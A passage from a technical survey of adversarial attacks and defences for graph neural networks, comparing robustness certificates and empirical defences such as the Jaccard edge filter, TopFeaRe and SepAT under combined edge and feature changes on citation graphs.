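The guarantee is weakest against added edges. With this noise, any particular missing edge appears in about 20 of a million copies of the original graph. Once the attacker adds the edge, it appears in 60% of the copies. Only the votes on those 20 copies can bound the votes on that 60%, so the guarantee covers even one added edge only if fewer than about 17 votes in a million go to another class. A single added word is much easier to cover, because the noise removes it from more than half of the copies, and five sixths of the vote for the original class is enough. Most of Nettack's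 direct attacks can make several changes, which can be new edges, so they lie outside the guarantee for nearly every paper.

Smoothing the features has little effect on accuracy. In the feature tests on Cora-ML, accuracy without an attack varied by at most two percentage points between noise settings, and some noise improved it, as hiding random parts of the input during training often does. Accuracy fell as edge noise grew stronger. These tests did not combine feature and edge noise, but edge noise would presumably cause most of the accuracy loss if both were applied.

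The choice of model also involves a trade-off between robustness to feature changes and robustness to edge changes. A graph attention network withstood more feature changes than a GCN or APPNP, a model that spreads its predictions along the edges in a PageRank-like way. APPNP was the most robust to edge changes, and the attention network was the least.

### One attacker has to use one graph

To measure safety against a global attack, *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many predictions a single altered graph can change. Certifying each node separately and counting the successes would let the attacker use a different altered graph against every node.

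Collective certificates use the fact that a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes up to two links away. Suppose two papers are too far apart for any one word deletion to affect both predictions. Each prediction is certified to withstand four deletions, and the attacker may make eight. Taken separately, the certificates guarantee neither prediction, because the attacker could make all eight deletions near either paper. But changing both predictions would take at least five deletions near each paper, or ten in all, so at least one prediction must stay the same.

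Let $b_m$ be the number of deletions at node $m$, and let $k_n$ be the smallest number that node $n$'s own certificate doesn't cover. The number of predictions at risk is at most

$$\max_b\ \#\Big\{n:\sum_{m\ \text{near}\ n}b_m\ge k_n\Big\}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_m b_m\le r.$$

When edges and words can both change, a single number $k_n$ is not enough to describe the guarantee. In the example with $q=0.99$, the smallest combinations of changes that the guarantee does not cover are eight words alone, one edge and six words, two edges and five words, three edges and three words, four edges and one word, or five edges alone. To get past the guarantee, an attacker has to make at least as many changes near the target as one of these combinations contains.

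Finding the exact maximum takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker make fractional changes. This can only make the attacker stronger, so the guarantee stays valid but becomes looser. On Cora-ML, the calculation took about two seconds for feature deletions alone and 107 seconds for feature and edge deletions together.

In the combined test, separate certificates guaranteed at least half of the predictions against at most 6 word deletions, while the collective certificate did so for up to 39. On Citeseer, with only word deletions allowed, the collective certificate raised the average certified radius from 7.18 to 351.73.

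The Citeseer figure of 351 deleted words is an average over attack budgets, with each budget weighted by the share of predictions that remain certified. The deletions are spread over a graph of 2,110 papers, or about one for every six papers, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical paper can lose 351 words. The collective certificate adds nothing against an attacker who targets only one paper.

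The gain also disappears when the attacker can add edges. A new edge can bring any paper within reach of any other, so distance no longer protects them. The attacker uses such an edge in the most harmful interaction from the earlier worked examples, altering a distant node and then connecting it to the target.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer certificates replace random noise with a fixed division of the graph, which makes the guarantee certain instead of 99% certain. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, assign each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs by a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the two nodes into a number. A trained network classifies the target in every subgraph, and the majority wins. If the top class has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $c_b$, the prediction survives as long as the number of changed votes is at most

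$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 80 votes against 15, the attacker can change 32 votes without effect.

Adding or deleting an edge changes at most one vote. Altering a node's features can affect another node only in subgraphs where the altered node still has an edge, so a node with 40 edges could change 40 votes. To avoid this, another version of AGNNCert splits each edge into two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges into the same subgraph. Altering or injecting a node then changes at most one vote, however many edges it has.

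This argument has a gap for node classification. Every subgraph contains the target with its full features, so an attacker who changes those features can change all $T$ votes at once. The proof covers only the effect on other nodes, but the theorem makes no exception for the target. The guarantee therefore holds for changes at other nodes but not for direct changes to the target's features.

Li and Wang report that their defence, AGNNCert, has a certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification with 200 changes. Without an attack, the defence lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 70% or 68% on Cora-ML, depending on the version, and from 86% to 81% or 82% on PubMed. In a test on protein graphs, where each whole graph gets one label, AGNNCert's guarantee covered 15 combined changes, compared with 7 for an earlier voting method that also split up the features.

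A guarantee against 200 changes needs at least 400 subgraphs, since an attacker can always overturn the result by changing slightly more than half of the votes. Dividing Cora-ML's 8,416 edges among 400 subgraphs leaves about 21 edges in each to connect nearly 3,000 papers. Most papers would then have no neighbours in most subgraphs, so the network would classify them by the words they contain.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines voting schemes that train a separate model on each part of the graph. On Cora-ML, splitting the graph into more than 50 parts removes nearly all connections, and the models do no better than a perceptron, which ignores edges and so is unaffected by changes to them. Li and Wang compare their method, AGNNCert, only with other certified defences. A perceptron trained on the same nodes would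 be a useful comparison, because it is also immune to every change at other nodes.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which divides the training graph in the same two ways and trains a new classifier on each subgraph. The guarantee covers combined changes to nodes, edges and features, but the same gap appears during training. A labelled node's own features are used to train every classifier, so changing them could alter all the classifiers at once. The paper rules out adding or deleting labelled nodes but not changing their features.

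Gosch and colleagues try to repair the sparse subgraphs with ST-GPA, which predicts likely missing edges within each part and adds them before training. It also labels additional nodes, either with a model's predictions or by spreading known labels along the edges. The resulting certificate covers poisoned edges and labels jointly, but it holds only if the features are clean. ST-GPA also uses the features to decide which part an edge belongs to, so changing a feature could move an edge from one part to another.

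| Certificate | Time of attack | Edge changes | Feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothing | After training | Deletions, and very few additions | Binary features only |
| Collective certificate | After training | Improves on separate certificates for deletions only | Improves on separate certificates |
| AGNNCert | After training | Additions and deletions | Any, except at the target |
| PGNNCert | Before training | Additions and deletions | Any, except at labelled nodes or the target |
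| ST-GPA | Before training | Additions and deletions, with changed labels | None |

None of these guarantees cover the attacks on text-attributed graphs. IMDGA, BadGraph and S-GAP's modification attack all rewrite the target's own text, which the voting methods don't protect, and the smoothing methods need features that are 0 or 1 instead of embeddings. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) may help, because it derives an exact guarantee for inputs that mix discrete and continuous values, such as edges and embeddings, although it wasn't designed specifically for graphs. Such a guarantee would hold only for embeddings that stay within a certain distance of the original, and a defender would still have to work out which rewritten texts meet that condition.

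### A bound on the average effect of both changes

Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, takes a different approach and bounds the probability that a random change within the budget moves the model's output by more than $\sigma$. By Markov's inequality, this probability is at most the average movement divided by $\sigma$. The thesis then splits the movement into a feature part and a structure part with the same triangle inequality as the 2024 paper by Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, taking the structure part at the already altered features. For a GCN with $L$ layers, the resulting bound is

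$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,w\left[\Big(\sum_u\hat w_u\Big)^2+B(1+Lw)\right],\qquad w=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the budget, $w$ is the product of the sizes of the trained weight matrices, $\hat w_u$ is the sum of the weights of the paths that start at node $u$, and $B$ is the maximum size of the feature matrix. The structure part again contains the interaction term, but $B$ limits the original features too, so this part is just as large when the attacker leaves the features alone. We therefore can't use the bound to tell how much changing features and edges together adds.

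The bound is also far too loose to certify real predictions. Since $\gamma$ limits a probability, any value above 1 is uninformative. If all nodes have the same number of edges, each $\hat w_u$ is 1, and on a graph of Cora's size the squared sum is about 7.3 million. The square may be a mistake, as it is missing from the thesis's theorem for features alone, but even without it the sum would be 2,708.

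The bound is more useful as a guide to design. In a two-layer network whose weight matrices both have size 2, $w$ is 4 and the structure part is $36B$ before multiplying by $\epsilon/\sigma$. If both matrices have size 1, the structure part is $3B$. Abbahaddou's model GCORN therefore keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which holds their size near 1.

Abbahaddou tested GCORN against changes to both inputs after training. Metattack, run on a surrogate GCN, altered the graph with a budget of 10% of the edges, and random Gaussian noise altered the features. The table gives accuracy after both changes, in per cent:

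| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.7 | 68.7 | 47.0 | 63.3 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 76.7 | 71.5 | 49.4 | 32.2 |
| RGCN | 78.1 | 68.9 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| GNN-SVD | 65.9 | 68.3 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| GNNGuard | 61.0 | 65.0 | 40.3 | 32.2 |
| ParsevalR | 77.6 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 65.4 |
| GCORN | 79.8 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 77.4 |

GCORN did best on all four datasets, beating the strongest alternative by 1.7 points on Cora and by 12 on Cora-ML. The Cora-ML column may contain a copying error, because GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard have identical accuracy and standard deviation.

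This joint attack is fairly weak. Most of Metattack's damage normally comes through retraining, which the test leaves out, and the noise wasn't designed to do harm or to work with the new edges. On Cora, the undefended GCN scored 76.7%, only 2.5 points below the 79.2% it scored without an attack in another of the thesis's tests. The table has no results for edge changes alone or noise alone, so it doesn't show what combining them added. Abbahaddou computed the edge changes on a GCN rather than on GCORN, and an attacker who knew about the defence might well do more damage.

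## Defences tested when both inputs change

Few published attacks fall within a certificate's limits, so most defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs. Many of them use node features to decide which edges to trust. This is a sensible way to catch an attacker who changes only edges, but an attacker who can also change features can alter the information these defences rely on.

### Deleting edges between papers that share no words

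Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, started with an attack of their own, IG-JSMA. It addresses the problem, familiar from Nettack and Metattack, that gradients are a poor guide to switching an edge or a word on or off. ReLU shows how badly this can go wrong. Its gradient at 0 is 0, yet raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient at $m$ points between a baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$:

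$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right).$$

ReLU has a gradient of 1 at each of the 20 points between 0 and 1, so the average gives the right answer. The attack uses a matrix of zeros as the baseline for scoring deletions and a matrix of ones for scoring additions. Every entry therefore changes at once, so the score for a single edge is still an approximation.

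IG-JSMA ranks edges and words by their integrated-gradient scores, then makes the highest-scoring change from either list until a shared budget runs out. It ranks them only once, whereas Nettack rescores them after each change. (The paper's pseudocode flips a word when the edge has the higher score, presumably by mistake.) A retrained GCN correctly classified 0% of 100 random targets on Cora and 1% on Citeseer. When the same attack used ordinary gradients, the GCN classified 4% and 6% correctly.

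All four attacks in the study did more damage by changing edges than by changing words, and changing words alone generally failed to change the predicted class. Wu and colleagues, who explain this the same way PEEGA's designers later did, report no success rates for word changes alone. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) do report them in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. With five word changes at the target on Cora, integrated gradients changed the predicted class of 13.0% of targets, Nettack 19.5% and the paper's own attack 23.0%.

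The attacks also tended to add edges between dissimilar nodes. In one example, Nettack could change both the words and the edges of a target paper with three neighbours. It deleted the target's link to a similar paper, added links to two papers that shared no words with the target, and did not change any words.

Wu and colleagues first tried letting the GCN learn a weight for each edge. On one attacked paper, the ordinary GCN predicted the wrong class with 99.8% confidence, while the GCN with learned weights predicted the right one with 91.2%. It had given low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar papers. They then replaced the learned weights with a simpler rule, based on the Jaccard similarity of the two papers' word sets $S_u$ and $S_v$:

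$$J_{uv}=\frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}.$$

Before training, the defender deletes every edge with a similarity of zero. (Ngo and colleagues describe the rule the wrong way round, as deleting edges whose similarity exceeds a threshold.) The table gives the share of 40 targets that the GCN classified correctly after each attack:

| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, Jaccard filter | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, Jaccard filter |
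|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5.0% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |

The graph that the paper calls Cora-ML has 2,708 papers and 1,433 words, the same numbers as Cora. Without an attack, the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points after the researchers dropped unusually poor runs.

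The recovery is impressive for a rule that makes one pass over the edges. But the tests don't support Wu and colleagues' claim that the defence is attack-independent, because none of the four attacks took the filter into account and all four favoured the edges it deletes.

### One word can get an edge past the filter

Suppose the target contains the words {1, 2, 3} and a paper from another field contains {4, 5, 6}. Their similarity is 0, so the filter deletes any edge between them. If the attacker adds word 4 to the target, the two papers share one word out of six, so their similarity rises to 1/6 and the filter keeps the edge.

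If two papers with $a$ and $b$ words have none in common, copying $s$ words from one to the other gives a similarity of $s/(a+b)$. One copied word is therefore enough to get an edge past a filter that deletes only edges with zero similarity. With about 51 words per paper, as in Cora-ML, a threshold of 0.1 would require 11 copied words. The defender can't raise the threshold much further, because genuine links often have low similarity too. The real neighbour that Nettack cut off in the example above had a similarity of 0.113.

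The attacker doesn't need a separate feature change for each new edge. Adding one common word to the target paper gives it a word in common with every paper that contains that word. If the filter's threshold is zero, so that it removes only edges between papers with no words in common, an attacker with eight changes could use one to add the word and seven to add edges to papers that contain it.

The filter also lets an attacker who changes features remove edges. If a paper shares only one word with a genuine neighbour, the attacker can delete that word, and the filter then removes the edge between them.

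An attacker who can't change the words can still get past the filter by linking the target to papers from other fields that already share a word with it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, call this the obvious pitfall of defences that look for a property typical of false edges. Editing words helps the attacker more when the threshold is high and few harmful papers pass the filter without edits.

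Wu and colleagues didn't test an attack that edits words to protect its false edges. S-GAP gives some idea of what to expect, since it kept most of its success after a filter undid its least plausible edge changes. But both the filter and the kind of model were different, so the result doesn't carry over to Jaccard similarity.

The filter doesn't work on graphs without node features. PolBlogs has none, so Wu and colleagues used an identity matrix in their place. No two blogs then share a feature, and the filter would delete every link. They tested the filter only on the two citation graphs.

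### Training on perturbed graphs

Instead of trying to spot false edges, a defender can train the model on data that already contains harmful changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, do this with a second network, a generator $G_\beta$, which learns changes that raise the loss while the graph network learns to lower it. For changes to features, the objective is

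$$\min_\theta\max_\beta\;L(X+\Delta_X,A,W,H),\qquad \Delta_X=G_\beta(X),\quad\|\Delta_X\|_p\le\delta_X.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the graph network's parameters, $W$ for its weight matrices and $H$ for its embeddings, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Three more objectives have the same form but put the change on $A$, $W$ or $H$. (The published algorithm tells both networks to descend the gradient. If they descended the same loss, the generator would help the graph network, so its step presumably has the opposite sign.)

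Their method, PerturbEmbedding, perturbs $H$. They argue that this covers the other cases, because a change to edges or features reaches the rest of the network only through the embeddings. They work this out for each input separately, but the same step also works for both at once. For a first layer $AXW$, the combined shift is

$$\Delta_H=\Delta_AXW+A\Delta_XW+\Delta_A\Delta_XW,$$

which includes the interaction term. So PerturbEmbedding could in principle prepare a model for joint attacks.

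This may not be enough, because training covers only shifts within the chosen size limit, and a false edge can cause a large one. A GCN also reuses the altered edges in its second layer, but Yang and colleagues perturbed only the first layer's output in their GCN tests.

Most of their results are for unattacked graphs. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent after training against each kind of learned perturbation. Chameleon, like Squirrel, is a low-homophily network of Wikipedia pages.

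| Perturbed in training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.28 | 76.68 | 87.38 | 64.56 | 50.72 |
| Features | 87.73 | 78.11 | 88.35 | 68.16 | 53.68 |
| Edges | 87.44 | 78.02 | 87.74 | 66.45 | 53.20 |
| Weights | 87.61 | 78.27 | 87.77 | 67.68 | 51.91 |
| Embeddings | 87.81 | 78.63 | 87.90 | 68.51 | 56.52 |

On the citation networks, the four versions differ by less than a point, which is within the usual variation between runs. Learned perturbations weren't clearly better than random ones. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, PerturbEmbedding did best with random perturbations in 11 and with learned ones in 10.

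The robustness tests involve only edges. Yang and colleagues added random edges, up to 30%, and separately ran Metattack and a gradient attack called PGD with a budget of 5%. They report that training with random perturbations helped against the random edges. They didn't attack the features, and they report no results for training on several kinds of perturbation together. The direct objective for a joint attacker would be

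$$\min_\theta\max_{\Delta_A,\Delta_X}\;L(X+\Delta_X,A+\Delta_A).$$

Their edge generator would need changing for this, because it only deletes edges and most attacks mainly add them.

### TopFeaRe: words and edges as one dynamic system

For the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *TopFeaRe*, borrowed a model from the study of dynamic systems. They describe the whole graph by a structural state $r$ and a feature state $q$:

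$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-Mr+\frac{\gamma_rq}{1+\gamma_rq},\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=-Cq+\frac{\gamma_qr}{1+\gamma_qr}.$$

$M$ is the nodes' average degree centrality, $C$ is the average difference between a node's features and its neighbours', and $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_q$ measure the strength of the connections. Each state decays by itself and gains support from the other. With $M=C=1$ and $\gamma_r=\gamma_q=2$, both states can rest at 0.5, where each loses 0.5 and gains $1/(1+1)=0.5$. After a small disturbance, they return to these values. Fan and colleagues take such a stable point as the graph's state of resilience to attack. (Their published formula gives a negative $q$ for the same values, so it seems to contain a sign error.)

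The defence is based on an analogy, not derived from how a GCN works, and the paper notes that other equations would also do. In practice, it is another edge filter. Each edge's score is a weighted sum of the overlap between its two nodes' neighbourhoods, out to two links (30%), and the cosine similarity between their features (70%). The defence deletes edges one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and restores an edge if deleting it did not raise the connection strength at its ends.

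This check depends more on features than the equations suggest. Suppose node $i$ has $K_i$ neighbours, and their features differ from its own by a total of $F_i$. As written, the structural strength adds $1/K_i$ for each neighbour, so it always equals 1. Only the feature strength, $K_i/F_i$, can rise. Deleting a neighbour raises it if that neighbour's features differ from the node's more than the average neighbour's do.

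For example, if four neighbours differ from a paper by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the strength is $4/1.4\approx2.9$. Deleting the edge to the last neighbour raises it to $3/0.6=5$, so the defence leaves that edge out. But if the attacker edits that neighbour's words until it also differs by 0.2, the strength is 5 with or without the edge, and the defence puts the edge back. A false neighbour that resembles the target also does less harm, though an experiment would be needed to measure how much harm remains.

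TopFeaRe therefore uses both inputs as evidence but repairs only the edges. Any altered words stay in the feature matrix.

Three of the test attacks have budgets that count only edges: Metattack, CE-PGD (a gradient attack), and DICE (which cuts links within groups and adds links between them). The table gives accuracy after Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges. The GCN-SVD defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation.

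| Dataset | GCN | Jaccard filter | GCN-SVD | TopFeaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 56.7% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 79.2% |
| Cora | 44.0% | 64.9% | 58.0% | 75.2% |
| Citeseer | 45.6% | 59.6% | 57.1% | 66.5% |
| Amazon Photo | 61.1% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| PubMed | Unreliable | 44.5% | 78.9% | 81.8% |

The PubMed figures for the plain GCN match those of another model on Cora-ML digit for digit, so they are probably a copying error.

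TopFeaRe's 16-point lead on Cora-ML shrinks to 1.8 points under CE-PGD and 3.3 under DICE. The benefit also depends on the model that trains on the cleaned graph. Under the same Metattack budget on Cora-ML, cleaning raised a GCN's accuracy by 22.6 points, but it added only 2.4 points for HANG and 0.05 for Mid-GCN, both designed for robustness.

Combining evidence from features and structure seems to help. With 25% of Cora-ML's edges changed, accuracy was 63.1% when only the features guided the deletions, 64.2% when only the structure did, and 79.2% when both did.

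The fourth attack was Nettack on Citeseer, and the paper doesn't specify whether it could change words. It would hardly matter, since five changes lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.0%. The attack was weak because all the targets had more than ten neighbours. TopFeaRe was more accurate than the GCN after the attack, at 84.9%, but it had started higher, at 86.2%.

### GJDNet and SepAT: one input at a time

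In *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "joint" means that the defence protects both the embeddings and the final classification, and doesn't refer to joint attacks. GJDNet compares a node with its neighbours in three learned projections of the features, and ignores neighbours whose similarity is far from typical for that node. It also draws a sphere around each class in the embedding space and can refuse to classify a node that falls outside every sphere.

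The tests changed only edges, using random changes, a global attack called Min-Max, and Nettack with feature changes switched off. With 25% of Cora's edges changed by Min-Max, GJDNet scored 77.7%, the Jaccard filter 74.2%, and a plain GCN with no defence 73.9%. On PubMed, GJDNet scored 68.0%, while SimPGCN, an older defence, scored 77.1%.

The neighbour filter depends on features, so it has the same weakness as the Jaccard filter. It also switches off for nodes with few neighbours. In a separate test on Cora, the best setting required at least seven neighbours, while the average paper in that dataset has about four.

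Refusing to classify could be more useful against a joint attack, because it doesn't depend on which input the attacker changed. Under Min-Max with a 5% budget, GJDNet rejected between 46% and 78% of the altered test nodes, depending on the dataset. These figures exclude clean nodes rejected by mistake. An attacker who knew where the spheres were could also aim for the middle of a sphere for the wrong class.

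The "separation" in the work by Mafi and colleagues is between the graph and the model's weights. They study only feature attacks, and derive the strongest one for a GCN without ReLU, assuming that the attacker can shift every feature by any amount within a total budget $\gamma$:

$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|}\;w_1^\top.$$

The vector $w_1$ is the feature direction to which the trained weights respond most strongly, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Every node moves in this direction by an amount proportional to the square root of its edge count. A node with an edge count of 16 therefore moves twice as far as one with 4.

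Their defence, SepAT, recomputes this shift at each training step and penalises the model if its output changes when the features move by $+\Delta X^\star$ or $-\Delta X^\star$. Under this attack, with a total shift of 10, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

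The test attack moves the features along the direction that SepAT trains against, so the gains may not extend to other attacks. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave edge changes for future work. Edge changes would matter because they alter the edge counts in $\tilde D$, and therefore the most damaging way to spread the feature changes.

| Defence | Edge changes in the tests | Feature changes in the tests |
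|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | Yes | Permitted, but rarely effective |
| PerturbEmbedding | Yes | None |
| TopFeaRe | Yes | None, except possibly under Nettack |
| GJDNet | Yes | None |
| SepAT | None | Yes |

The closest tests to a joint attack are the 2019 tests of the Jaccard filter and a test of GCORN that combined Metattack's edge changes with random noise in the features. Neither involved an attacker that chose the edge and feature changes to work together against the defence.

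### Why the attacker should know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues categorised 49 published defences, picked seven popular ones, including the Jaccard filter, and built adaptive edge attacks against each. Most of the defences were no better than an undefended GCN, or only slightly better. GCN-SVD did worst, with accuracy on Cora-ML as low as 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

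They find the part of the defence that blocks the attack and replace it while searching for changes. GCN-SVD's low-rank step gives unstable gradients, so they replaced it with a weight on each changed edge that estimates how much of the edge would survive the step. They recommend switching off filters with a hard threshold during the search so that every edge has a usable gradient. The final test always uses the complete defence.

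These attacks change edges, and only one of the seven defences had considered feature changes at all. Against a defence that checks edges with words, a joint attacker has more to gain than the undefended model would suggest, because the defence itself can create an interaction between the two. The numbers below are invented. They give the correct class's lead at a target when the attacker adds a false edge and the one word that gets it past the Jaccard filter:

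| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Edge only | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Interaction term | 0 | −0.60 |

Without the filter, the edge change alone causes an error, and the word change adds almost nothing. With the filter, neither change works alone, but together they do the same damage as without it. Testing edge and feature attacks only separately would make the defence look successful.

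An ordinary joint attack could also miss the pair. If the attacker computes the changes on an undefended surrogate, as in Nettack, the search picks the edge for its effect alone, and nothing leads it to add that particular word. A greedy search on the defended model is no more likely to find the pair, since the edge scores zero and the word scores only 0.02. An adaptive attacker would treat the edge and its easiest covering word as a single candidate that counts as two changes.

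Few real attackers will know a defence in such detail, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that attacks without this knowledge are still relevant to security. But those attacks only measure protection against an attacker who hasn't adapted to the defence. A defence can also be worth having if it makes an adaptive attack harder without stopping it. For the Jaccard filter, this could be measured by counting how many more changes a joint attacker needs to flip the same targets once the filter is in place.
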